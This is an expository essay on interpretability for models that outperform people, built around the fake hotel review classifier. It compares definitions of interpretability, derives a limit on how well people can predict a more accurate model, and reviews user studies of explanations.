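# Interpreting models on tasks humans cannot do well: when explanations of predictions remain meaningful

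## Models, explanations and tasks that people do badly

Interpretability is the part of machine learning concerned with making a model's outputs understandable to people. It is usually defined by whether a person can understand why the model gave an output, or by whether a person can predict that output in advance. Both definitions are fairly easy to apply when people already know the right answers, as in sorting photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. They are harder to apply when the model does a task that people do badly or cannot do at all, and the purpose of an explanation is also less clear.

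Spotting fake hotel reviews is one task that people do badly. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, collected 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels. They also paid 400 online workers a dollar each to invent a review of one of the same hotels. The workers were told to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a fake review that sounded real. Three students judged 160 of the reviews and got 61.9, 56.9 and 53.1 per cent right, where guessing gives 50. For two of the three, the score was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The best classifier reached 89.8 per cent. The feature that counted most towards "deceptive" was the word "chicago".

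If a program flags a hotel review as fake and highlights the word "Chicago" as its reason, a traveller reading the review learns that the word pushed the program's output towards "fake". Whether she also learns anything about fake reviews depends on why the word carries such weight. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons. One is an accident of the data, since the workers were all writing about hotels in Chicago. The other is that people who make up a stay have few specifics to offer, such as a street or a neighbourhood, and so fall back on the name of the city. The first reason is not enough on its own, because the genuine reviews were about Chicago hotels too. It explains why the city named is Chicago, while the lack of specifics would explain why the fake reviews rely on the city's name. Only the second reason is useful to a traveller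 choosing a hotel in Lisbon, and she can't learn either reason from the highlighted word.

The classifier does better than people on this collection of reviews, but perhaps not far beyond it. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) found a wider gap on an enlarged set of 1,600 reviews, where a simple classifier was 87 per cent accurate and unaided people were 51.1 per cent accurate. They advise treating the machine's accuracy with caution, since deception in general is a much messier problem. Estimates of human accuracy vary a little. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) gives 57 per cent for positive reviews and 61 per cent for negative ones. Although the classifier is old and simple by present standards, researchers keep returning to the experiments built on it, most recently in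 *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) and *Beyond AI advice* (2026), because the true answers are on record and ordinary readers are bad at the task.

### What an explanation can consist of

A trained model is a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, with numerical settings that a computer has adjusted to fit a stock of examples. A prediction is the model's output for one input; the word implies nothing about the future. The hotel-review classifier is about as simple as trained models get. It is a linear support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and computes

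ŷ = sign(w · x + b)

where x lists how often each word occurs in the review (scaled for length), w lists the weights and b is a constant. In other words, it adds up the weights of the words on the page, adds the constant, and reads the answer off the sign of the total. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, compared a model of this kind with BERT, a neural network for language. The linear model got 86.3 per cent of the test reviews right and BERT got 90.9. But BERT has no single weight for "Chicago", because the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so any explanation of its output has to come from some further procedure.

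The most common kind of explanation is *feature importance*, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Lai and colleagues highlighted the ten highest-scoring words in each review, using red for words that suggested the review was fake and green for words that suggested it was genuine. In a linear model, a word's score is its weight. For a network, a method such as LIME fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained, and uses that model's weights as the scores.

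Other forms of explanation go beyond individual words. An explanation by *example* shows the reader comparable cases. Lai and Tan showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data beside the review being judged. A *counterfactual* is a changed input that would have produced a different output. For example, if the review had named a street instead of the city, the classifier would have labelled it genuine. *Concept-based* methods relate the output to a quality that people have a name for. The traveller might learn that the flag depended on how little the review said about the layout of the rooms.

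An explanation can also be a piece of text. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they judge whether a review is real. The interviewees mentioned cues such as experiential detail, a coherent story and plausible emotion. The researchers then had a language model write explanations around those cues, and 166 people rated them against highlighted words. The written explanations scored better on understandability, satisfaction and trust, among other measures. These ratings don't measure *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and people can be satisfied with an unfaithful explanation. A text written around the reader's own cues could easily cite missing detail when a handful of pronouns decided the prediction. Highlights drawn from a linear model's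 weights are faithful but may mean nothing to the reader.

### The true answer, the model's answer and the gap between them

To say what the traveller does and does not understand, it helps to keep apart three things that Chen and colleagues define. The *task function*, f, takes an input to its correct answer (they call it the task decision boundary). The *model function*, g, takes an input to the model's output (their model decision boundary). The *model error*, z, records whether the two differ:

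z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise.

The table below applies these to five invented reviews and an invented classifier, whose weights have the same direction as the real one's. "Chicago" has a weight of 2, "my" and "husband" have a weight of 1 each, and "small", "bathroom", "floor" and "location" have a weight of −1 each. Every other word has a weight of 0. The classifier predicts "fake" if the total is above zero.

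| Review | Where it came from | Total | f (truth) | g (output) | z (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My husband adored Chicago!" | A paid writer who never stayed | 4 | fake | fake | 0 |
| "Small bathroom, quiet floor, good location." | A guest | −4 | genuine | genuine | 0 |
| "Small bathroom, quiet floor, good location." | Someone who never stayed and copied the guest's review | −4 | fake | genuine | 1 |
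| "Handy Chicago location, small bathroom." | A guest | −1 | genuine | genuine | 0 |
| "Nicer than our last hotel, in Chicago." | A guest at a hotel in New York | 2 | genuine | fake | 1 |

The New York review adapts a case from Lai and colleagues. In a review of a hotel outside Chicago, the city's name may be a specific point of comparison, and the pattern that the model learned then fails. An explanation would highlight "Chicago" both in this review, where the output is wrong, and in the review about the adoring husband, where it is right. As Chen and colleagues point out, explanation methods generally use only g. The column for f comes from knowing who slept in which hotel.

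The copied review poses a different problem, which Lai and Tan mention in a footnote. Its text is identical to that of a genuine review, so no rule that uses only the text can classify both correctly. Strictly speaking, f is then not a function of the text. One can either include more than the text in the input or treat f as giving probabilities, and Chen and colleagues allow for the latter.

Whether someone wants to understand f, g or z depends on their role. A doctor or judge using a model mostly wants to get closer to f, the right diagnosis or forecast. A developer wants to understand z in order to repair g. A loan applicant whom the model has turned down may care about g and especially z, since an error is grounds for appeal. An auditor wants to know whether g and z comply with the law. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies that tested explanations on people and could sort their measures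 of understanding into the same three categories. The meaning of a claim that an explanation "improved understanding" therefore depends on which of the three the study measured.

### Emulation and discovery

How much of f does a person already have? Lai and colleagues drew the distinction that later work uses, between models that emulate people and models that discover something people did not know. (The idea, without the names, is already in Lai and Tan.)

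In an *emulation task* the correct answers are human judgements. In object recognition, the standard example, people label photographs and the model is trained to reproduce the labels. Because people set the standard, when a model outscores them, researchers usually suspect that it has overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of the data set. In a *discovery task* the answers come from events in the world, such as whether a defendant commits a crime while out on bail, or whether a reviewer stayed at the hotel. Human judgements do not determine those answers and can be quite wrong.

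Explanations serve different purposes on tasks people do well and tasks they do badly. If a model labels a dog as a wolf, a person looking at the output already knows it is wrong, and the explanation can help her find out why. This is debugging, and its natural use is to prepare the model to run unattended. When a model judges whether a review is fake, she does not know whether the output is wrong. She might hope to learn a pattern from the model, or to recognise that the pattern is spurious and will fail on new cases. In *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) suspect that scores on words or pixels are inadequate for this, because people have few strong intuitions to relate them to. They suggest that examples or explanations in ordinary language may succeed where the scores fail, but they offer this as a hypothesis and report no test of it.

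Emulation and discovery are the two ends of a scale. Lai and colleagues note that a model which emulates experts can bring discoveries to novices, so a task's place on the scale depends on who is using the model. It also depends on where the training answers come from. A model that learns from radiologists' readings of scans is emulating radiologists, but one trained on the same scans with the results of later biopsies may pick up something that radiologists miss.

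Models can also do badly on tasks at the discovery end. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from ones written by a language model. People averaged 50.8 per cent accuracy. Language models did no better on the same test, and some did worse.

### Why people fail at a task

An explanation needs to supply different things depending on why the person cannot do the task unaided. The five reasons below are a working division, not an established taxonomy, and the boundaries between them are not sharp.

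Sometimes a person does a task badly only because they lack training that other people have. Most people cannot diagnose prostate cancer from a scan. A radiologist can do much better because she knows where the prostate lies and what a dark patch may indicate. If a model highlights the dark patch, she can judge whether it is in the right place and looks like a tumour. A layperson sees only a highlighted patch, so the explanation would have to include some of what the radiologist knows. A radiologist could write that part, and could check the model in the meantime.

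Explaining a prediction is harder when it depends on a signal that nobody perceives, such as whatever in a retinal photograph reveals the patient's sex. More teaching of the existing kind will not help, because the teachers don't see the signal either. The explanation has to make the signal visible, for example by exaggerating it or by showing pairs of images that differ in the signal and as little as possible in anything else. Marking the region that contains the signal helps, but a person can look at the right region and still not see it.

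A person may also understand a task perfectly but be unable to do it because it requires too much calculation. For example, anyone can understand the problem of finding the shortest route through fifty cities and add up the length of a proposed route, but there are far too many routes to compare. Explaining a model's answer by highlighting the roads that mattered most would be of little use. The person needs a shorter argument that rules out many routes at once, in steps she can check one by one.

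In other cases, the person lacks a concept. A chess player may see everything on the board and have time to calculate, but have no category that connects the relevant facts. Human players may lack the concepts behind some moves by AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Without the concept, an explanation in the player's existing vocabulary will be either inaccurate or extremely long. A better explanation would have to teach the concept, presumably through well-chosen positions, and would succeed if the player could then recognise a new example without help.

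The remaining possibility is an outcome that nobody can predict much better than chance from the information available. The copied hotel review is a clear example, because nothing in its text sets it apart. The product reviews that Meng and colleagues used may be another, although failure by people and general-purpose language models does not prove that there is no signal. The same paper cites earlier work in which a model trained for the purpose did detect machine-written reviews. Where there is almost no signal, an explanation should convey the uncertainty by showing how often similar outputs are right and what further information, such as a proof of purchase, would settle the matter. A list of plausible reasons for a near-random outcome would leave the person worse off than no explanation.

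Actual tasks mix these reasons, as fake hotel reviews show. Readers can see the words that give a fake review away, but they tend to attend to other cues. Ott and colleagues cite a study of online dating in which people trying to spot deceptive profiles relied on cues, such as second-person pronouns, that were unrelated to deception. Weighing many faint cues also takes calculation, which a linear model does instantly and a reader can hardly do at all. Lack of training plays some part, but in experiments by Lai, Liu and Tan, a short tutorial on the model's patterns brought people to only about 60 per cent accuracy, so either the tutorial taught too little or training was not what people mainly lacked.

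## Two definitions of interpretability: understanding the cause and predicting the output

A tutorial on the fake-review classifier may teach a person a good deal about the classifier but little about fake reviews. Whether that makes the classifier more interpretable to her depends on how interpretability is defined. *Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, defines it as "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision" or, alternatively, the degree to which a human can "consistently predict the model's result". A model can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other.

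### Where the definitions come from

Molnar took the definition about causes from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. Miller took it from Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). Miller writes "observer" where Molnar writes "human", and he uses "decision" for any output of an AI system, including a classifier's label.

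Miller also adopts Biran and Cotton's distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. A justification shows why the decision is good, but it need not describe how the system reached it. For example, a bank might justify refusing a loan by pointing to the applicant's debts, even though its program rejected him because of his postcode. To understand the cause, in Miller's sense, the applicant would have to know about the postcode.

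Miller reports that people rarely expect a complete account of a cause. They pick out one or two causes, and they usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. In his example, a program sorts pictures of arthropods, and a user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle". It is enough to tell her that the animal has eight legs, without mentioning its eyes or wings. If she then asks why eight legs should mean "spider", the answer is that almost all the eight-legged animals in the training data had that label. Both answers give a cause of the same output, but a traveller who is shown the highlighted word "Chicago" gets only the first kind.

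The definition about prediction goes back to *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), which calls a method interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Molnar's version makes this yes-or-no condition a matter of degree, which seems harmless, but it also replaces "correctly and efficiently" with "consistently". That changes the meaning, because the 2016 wording excludes a user who consistently predicts the opposite of what the model does, as well as one who predicts correctly but only after a week of arithmetic.

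Kim and colleagues measured both accuracy and speed in a pilot study with four participants. Their method summarises a large collection of images by selecting typical examples (prototypes) and atypical ones (criticisms). Participants assigned photographs of animals to one of six related groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They got 87.5 per cent right with prototypes and criticisms, 75 per cent with prototypes alone, 56 per cent with the full set of images and 55 per cent with a random selection. They were fastest with prototypes alone, at about a minute a question. With so few participants and standard deviations of 20 to 41 percentage points, the ranking is only suggestive.

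The participants had to predict which group the animal in the photograph belonged to, and this matters more here than their scores. The group is the correct answer to the task (f), not the output of a trained classifier (g). Kim and colleagues chose these images partly because sorting them takes no specialised training. So the experiment behind the predictive definition tested whether people could learn a task from examples, and it used a task that people can learn this way.

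Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposes a stricter condition called *simulatability*. A person should be able to take the input and all the model's parameters (its numerical settings) and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. She has to follow the model's own procedure and can't rely on a hunch or a rule of thumb. Later writers use the word more loosely for how well a person can predict a model's output by any means. Lipton notes that the condition could apply to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction. These can differ greatly in a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, because the tree may have thousands of branches while any single prediction follows one path from the root to a leaf.

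*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes tests with human participants. In *forward simulation*, a participant sees an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant also sees the output and must say how to change the input so that the model gives a different one.

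| Definition or test | Who | With what in hand | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, after Biran and Cotton | An observer | Left open | Understand the cause of a decision |
| Kim and colleagues | A user | Left open | Predict results correctly and efficiently |
| Simulatability, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* | A person | The input and all the parameters | Carry out every calculation in a reasonable time |
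| Forward simulation | A participant | An explanation and an input | Give the model's output |
| Counterfactual simulation | A participant | An explanation, an input and its output | Give a change to the input that would change the output |

Counterfactual simulation falls between predicting a model's output and understanding its cause. In a later essay, Miller describes explainability as understanding both why a decision was made and how to change the inputs to get a different answer. On many philosophical accounts, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, so someone who knows which changes would alter an output knows at least part of its cause.

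### Four test cases

The blanks under "With what in hand" matter a good deal for a model that is only a list. Suppose the list contains all ten billion ten-digit codes, each marked "accept" or "reject" with no pattern to the answers. Nobody could memorise it, so a person without the list can only guess. With the list in numerical order, she can find any code in at most 34 comparisons by repeatedly halving the range, and so predict every output correctly and fairly quickly. She can even do counterfactual simulation by looking up the 90 codes that differ from hers in one digit.

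All she knows about why the model rejects a particular code is that its entry reads "reject", and there is nothing else in the model to know. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, would not accept this as an explanation. They discuss a loan applicant who learns only that the algorithm's output was "no", and compare this with telling a child "because I said so". They also argue that being able to predict a system's results isn't enough if we don't know why we get them. It seems unfair to ask for a further "why" from a patternless list, since it has none. Still, she can't infer anything about the other codes from one code, and most people who ask for an explanation hope to learn something that applies to other cases.

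Long multiplication is the opposite case. A model might multiply two twenty-digit numbers and report the twentieth digit of the product, counting from the right. A person who remembers the method from school understands every step and can reproduce the output with 210 single-digit multiplications, plus carrying. If an afternoon counts as a reasonable time, the model meets Lipton's condition. Yet she can't predict the digit without doing the calculation, even though she fully understands what produces it.

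Whether she understands the output is debatable. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) cites a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, on which a theory is intelligible to a scientist who can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. By that standard she does not understand why the twentieth digit is a 3. But she can foresee that the product will have 39 or 40 digits, and she can work out its last digit with a single multiplication. Even with the same procedure, her ability to foresee the result depends on which part of it she wants to know.

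People can also predict a model's output without knowing its cause. Lipton describes a data set in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A classifier trained on it might learn to label anything orange as a basketball. A user who has never thought about colour could predict its output on every photograph like those in the data set by recognising basketballs. She would score perfectly on forward simulation but be wrong about the cause. A blue basketball or an orange traffic cone would reveal her mistake. Counterfactual simulation would too, because she would not think to change the ball's colour.

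Her predictions come from knowing what a basketball looks like. People can also learn to predict a model's outputs from a simplified model, such as a short set of rules that agrees with a neural network on most inputs but computes its answers differently. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) recommends simplified models for teaching trained professionals to predict what a complex system will decide and how it might fail. The paper distinguishes these models from explanations as philosophers and sociologists understand them, and likens them to a do-it-yourself kit, because a practitioner can use one to work out for herself what would happen if an input changed. Her answers will be only as accurate as the simplified model's match to the real one, which may be poor on the unusual inputs she is worried about.

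An explanation can also be convincing and false. The invented hotel-review classifier flags "My husband adored Chicago!" as fake, with a total of 4. Suppose a reader is told that the review was flagged for its gushing emotion. This sounds sensible, but "adored" has a weight of 0 and contributed nothing. If she believes the explanation, she will expect "fake" for gushing reviews and "genuine" for restrained ones. She would correctly predict the classifier's output on four of the five invented reviews, missing only "Nicer than our last hotel, in Chicago." But if someone changed "adored" to "visited", she would wrongly expect the label to change, when the total would stay at 4 and the label would still be "fake".

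This reader feels that she understands the cause, and she predicts quite well, but her account of the cause is wrong. Satisfaction ratings like those Naveed and colleagues collected would not reveal her mistake. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about models that process language, urges researchers to separate their goals for an interpretation and to treat faithfulness as a criterion of its own. But Miller points out that if an explainer's aim is to win someone's trust, a persuasive but less likely explanation could serve better than the true one.

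Prediction and understanding are still connected. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider, who held that people look for explanations to build a stable model they can use for prediction and control. If Heider is right, people seek understanding partly to predict better, so it makes sense to test their understanding by asking them to predict. Correct predictions on ordinary inputs are weak evidence of understanding, as the basketball user shows. The evidence is much stronger when the inputs have been altered to separate the rival causes, although a person could still pass without understanding anything by consulting a big enough list.

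### Does interpretability belong to the model?

Engineers often describe decision trees and linear models as interpretable and neural networks as opaque, as if interpretability were a property of the model, like its size. This has some justification, since all people have limited memory and calculate slowly. Lipton accepts that what counts as a "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks people can disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude, so some models are too large for anyone to step through. Donald Michie's "human window", the range of programs whose memory and calculation demands a person can meet, rests on the same limits. Treating interpretability this way is also practical, since a hospital can count two models' parameters before choosing between them, even if it doesn't know who will use them in three years.

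Counting parameters does not support the usual labels. As *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out, a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Small models can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weakened immunity, so a person could carry out the whole calculation by hand and still draw the wrong lesson about vaccines. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), Lage and colleagues involved people in choosing a model instead of relying on proxies for interpretability such as the number of operations, and their results suggested that different proxies suit different tasks.

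Some philosophers treat interpretability as a property of explanations rather than systems. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, counts an explanation as interpretable if the person affected by the decision can understand it. Erasmus and colleagues develop a similar view in more detail. One of their examples is an 18-layer neural network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. To explain one of its outputs, someone could list the values of the input image, every weight and every connection, and deduce the result. The list would be so long that almost nobody could follow it. Erasmus and colleagues argue that it would still be an explanation, because a long deduction is as valid as a short one. In their view, complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation.

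On their account, *interpretation* is when a person turns an explanation into a more understandable one. She might restrict it to a single patient, replace the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs, or only supply a meaning. For example, if an explanation refers to a variable *v*, and someone finds out that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on the scan, she can rewrite the explanation in those terms. The network has not changed, but a radiologist can now follow the explanation, though someone who has never looked at a mammogram may still not understand it.

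That last point favours treating interpretability as a relation between a model, a person and a purpose. Besold and Uckelman go further and make explanation itself depend on context. In their example, someone asks why a car is red. In a physics lesson, the answer is the wavelengths of light it reflects. Among friends who know that the owner dislikes red, the answer may be that the dealer had no other colour. Both answers are true, but only one explains anything in each setting. They argue that an explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question and enable the hearer to act in a more informed way. It need not be strictly true, provided it approximates the truth.

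Erasmus and colleagues resist the idea that an account must produce understanding to be an explanation. If it had to, the same account would be an explanation for an engineer but not for a radiologist, and it would be hard to say what the radiologist had failed to understand. Separating explanation from understanding, as they do, seems preferable for models that outperform people. The weights alone determine whether "Chicago" raised the classifier's total, though whether a traveller can use that fact depends on her.

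Treating interpretability as a relation has a drawback. A company could claim that its model is interpretable after testing it on unusually expert readers or with unusually easy questions, and two studies with different participants may not be comparable. But the four test cases are hard to describe in any other way. The list of codes is predictable only to a person who has it in front of her. In the multiplication case, a person can predict the last digit of the product but not the twentieth. The remedy is to report who the readers were, what information they had and what they had to do with it, and to hold all of these fixed when comparing models. *Explanations are a Means to an End* similarly argues that researchers should design and judge explanations with a specific use in mind.

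Such a report should also state how well the reader knows the task. The user who predicted the basketball classifier needed no explanation, because she could already recognise a basketball and the classifier was nearly always right about them. A high score from her would be weak evidence that an explanation had helped. A traveller reading hotel reviews doesn't know which ones are fake, so if she predicts the classifier better than by guessing, she must have learned from the explanation or from watching how the classifier behaves. She is therefore a better subject for testing an explanation, but her task is much harder because the classifier is better than she is at telling real reviews from fake ones.

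## Predicting a model that does the task better than you do

If a traveller could predict the fake-review classifier's output on every review, she could spot fake reviews as well as the classifier does by giving her predictions as her answers. Since she can't spot fake reviews that well, she can't predict every output either. The same is true of anyone predicting a model that is better than they are at the task, and simple arithmetic gives the minimum share of outputs they must get wrong.

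### A ceiling on hard tasks and a floor on easy ones

The derivation is elementary and comes from none of the studies below. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, the share of inputs on which its output g(x) equals the correct answer f(x). Let *s* be the share of inputs on which a person correctly predicts the output. Let *h* be the accuracy she would have if she gave those same predictions as her answers to the task. If her prediction matches the output and the output is correct, then her prediction is the correct answer too. So she can give a wrong answer only where she mispredicted the model or the model made an error:

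1 − h ≤ (1 − s) + (1 − a), and therefore h ≥ s + a − 1.

Now suppose that, with the information in front of her, she has no way of getting more than a share h* of the answers right. Then h cannot exceed h*, and

s ≤ 1 − (a − h*).

Her error rate in predicting the model must be at least the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy she can reach on the task herself. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time and she can't exceed 55 per cent, she can correctly predict at most 65 per cent of its outputs.

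She is unlikely to get near that ceiling. On a task with two possible answers, she would have to predict every one of the model's errors to reach 65 per cent. If her mistakes are independent of the model's, she will match its output on only 54 per cent of inputs (49.5 per cent where both are right and 4.5 per cent where both are wrong).

On tasks that people do well, the same reasoning sets a minimum on how accurately a person can predict the model. If she and the model are each right 95 per cent of the time, they disagree on at most 10 per cent of inputs. She can predict at least 90 per cent of the model's outputs by answering the questions herself, even if she knows nothing about the model. Her score, like the basketball user's perfect score, would be weak evidence that she understood the model.

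The table applies the arithmetic to tasks with two possible answers. All figures are percentages, and the accuracies for hotel reviews come from Lai and Tan.

| Case | Model's accuracy (a) | Accuracy of her predictions as answers (h) | Lowest possible s | s if mistakes are unrelated | Highest possible s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hard task | 90 | 55 | 45 | 54 | 65 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 87 | 51.1 | 38 | 51 | 64 |
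| An easy task | 95 | 95 | 90 | 90.5 | 100 |
| An easy task, with test items chosen so that the model is right on half | 50 | 95 | 45 | 50 | 55 |

In the last row, experimenters pick test items so that the model is wrong on half of them, which stops people from scoring well just by knowing the right answers. This also raises the ceiling on hard tasks. A person limited to 55 per cent on ordinary inputs could in principle predict 81 per cent of the 90-per-cent model's outputs on such a test by foreseeing all of its errors and 61 per cent of its correct outputs. So a score from a balanced test shouldn't be compared with the ceiling for ordinary inputs.

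The best score she could get with the information she has, h*, may be higher than the score she gets when she gives her own opinion. Suppose the traveller has noticed that the classifier flags "Chicago" but thinks the pattern is silly. She may predict "fake" for the classifier and answer "genuine" for herself. If she correctly predicts 80 per cent of the outputs of a classifier that is 87 per cent accurate, her predictions must be right about the reviews at least 67 per cent of the time, whether or not she believes them. She has then learned something about fake reviews without realising it. Experimenters could detect this by scoring people's predictions against the true answers as well as against the model's outputs.

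### Ways round the limit

An explanation can raise the ceiling on how well a person predicts the model by revealing the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, note that many explanations make forward simulation trivial in this way. LIME, for instance, comes with the model's predicted probability, so a person who sees it can score almost perfectly. She could also copy the output as her own answer and be as accurate as the model, so the inequality no longer limits her score. But she may be no better at predicting the model's next output without an explanation of it. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs the explanations covered.

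An explanation can also raise the ceiling by teaching the task. If a tutorial raises the traveller's accuracy from 55 to 75 per cent, the ceiling on her predictions of a model that is 90 per cent accurate rises from 65 to 85 per cent. Unless she has the model's outputs or a way to calculate them, she can become good at predicting a better model on new inputs only by learning the task. To predict the model perfectly, she would have to become at least as good at the task as the model is.

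The remaining option is to predict something less specific than the output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, calls this situation *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A club player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves, since if she could, she would play as well as he does, but she can be confident that she will lose to him. Under the Elo rating system, a player facing someone rated 400 points higher should expect to score about 0.09 points a game, with a draw worth half a point. Her confidence comes from knowing what the grandmaster is trying to achieve and how often he succeeds, and she doesn't need to know why he made any particular move.

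Similarly, if a classifier has been right nine times out of ten, the traveller can expect about ninety of its next hundred labels to be right without knowing what any of them will be. This may be enough for her to decide whether to rely on it, but she could learn it from a track record without any explanation.

Other partial predictions do depend on knowing how the model works. With the invented classifier from the first section, a person who knows the weights of a few words can predict that adding "my" to a review can only push the total towards "fake", and that changing "adored" to "visited" makes no difference. She can also predict that the model may misjudge a genuine review of a New York hotel that mentions Chicago as a comparison. She can do all of this without being able to tell which reviews are fake. Chen and colleagues found measures of this kind in their survey, including a study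 that asked participants which feature influenced the model most and what effect changing a feature would have.

But someone who is worse at the task than the model can predict its failures only to a limited extent. When there are only two labels, anyone who knows the model's output and whether it is wrong also knows the correct answer. The traveller might learn that the classifier does badly on hotels outside Chicago, but if she could pick out each error, she would be better at the task than the classifier.

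Counterfactual simulation is also easier than predicting from scratch, because the person starts with the model's output on a similar input. If most changes in the test leave the output the same, she can score well by always predicting "no change". A fair test needs a comparison with people who see the original output but no explanation.

### What people could predict in experiments

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to address these problems. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 of their predictions about two neural networks. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative with 81 per cent accuracy, and the other used census records to classify whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83 per cent accuracy. Hase and Bansal kept the test inputs separate from the inputs they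 explained, and balanced the forward test so that guessing the true answer wouldn't help.

In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then reviewed the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input with its output and predicted the model's output for an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. The tests used five types of explanation: LIME, a rule that was usually sufficient for the output, a series of edits that changed the output, a similar case, and a combination of these.

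Students averaged about 63 per cent on text and 71 per cent on the census records before seeing any explanations, so they had already learned something about the models. Explanations had a statistically significant effect in only two of 20 comparisons. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, and similar cases raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by about 10. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. The margins of error were mostly around 10 points, so the other explanations may have had moderate effects that the study was too small to detect. Students' ratings of the explanations did not reliably show which ones would help them predict.

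One item shows how a correct explanation can fail to support a prediction. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the rule-based explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that label. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes. The rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so students could not use it to predict the network's label for the altered version. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after students saw the explanations.

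The film reviews are close to an emulation task, since most people can tell praise from criticism. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) included one task that lay people can't do, which was telling Betulaceae leaves from Celastraceae leaves. They chose these two plant families because people could not separate them by leaf shape, so participants would have to rely on details such as veins and margins. The explanations were heat maps marking the parts of an image that most affected the model's prediction.

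Colin and colleagues tested 1,150 people on three sets of images, and each person saw only one kind of explanation or none. They criticised studies in which the same people predict first without explanations and then with them, because people may improve through practice. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs on seven new images, and repeated this twice. The new images had no heat maps, so the explanations couldn't give the outputs away.

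| Images | No explanation (three sessions) | A heat-map method that did well (three sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 56, 66, 63 per cent | 78, 86, 84 per cent (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves | 70, 77, 79 per cent | 83, 89, 82 per cent (Saliency) |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 59, 62, 59 per cent | None beat the no-explanation group |

The leaf result is consistent with the ceiling, even though lay people predicted a botanical classifier up to 89 per cent of the time. If the classifier was right on 90 per cent of the leaves in that session, their predictions must have named the correct family at least 79 per cent of the time. In that case, they had learned to tell these leaves apart, and largely from the model's outputs alone, since even the group without heat maps predicted the classifier 79 per cent of the time. Alternatively, the classifier did poorly on the test leaves and the participants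 learned its mistakes. Either way, 15 examples may be enough for lay people to partly learn a task they couldn't do when they arrived, so their initial ability doesn't fix h* for the whole experiment.

Heat maps worked well for the huskies and wolves because the model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, which people can recognise once they know to look for it. They worked less well for the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because heat maps show which part of an image the model uses, but not which feature of that part. If the map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know whether their width or their pointedness matters. Across the three image sets, heat maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. The heat maps' measured faithfulness did not predict how useful they were.

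People can also predict a model well without gaining any practical benefit from doing so. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or did not. All four groups saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. For each apartment, participants guessed the model's prediction, then saw it, then gave their own estimate of the sale price.

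A similar inequality holds for prices, which are not simply right or wrong. If a person gave her predictions of the model as her own estimates, their average error would be at most her average error in predicting the model plus the model's average error. Participants who could see both weights of the two-feature model could get around the limit by calculating the price it would give, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and so on. As expected, they predicted the model best. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw no weights.

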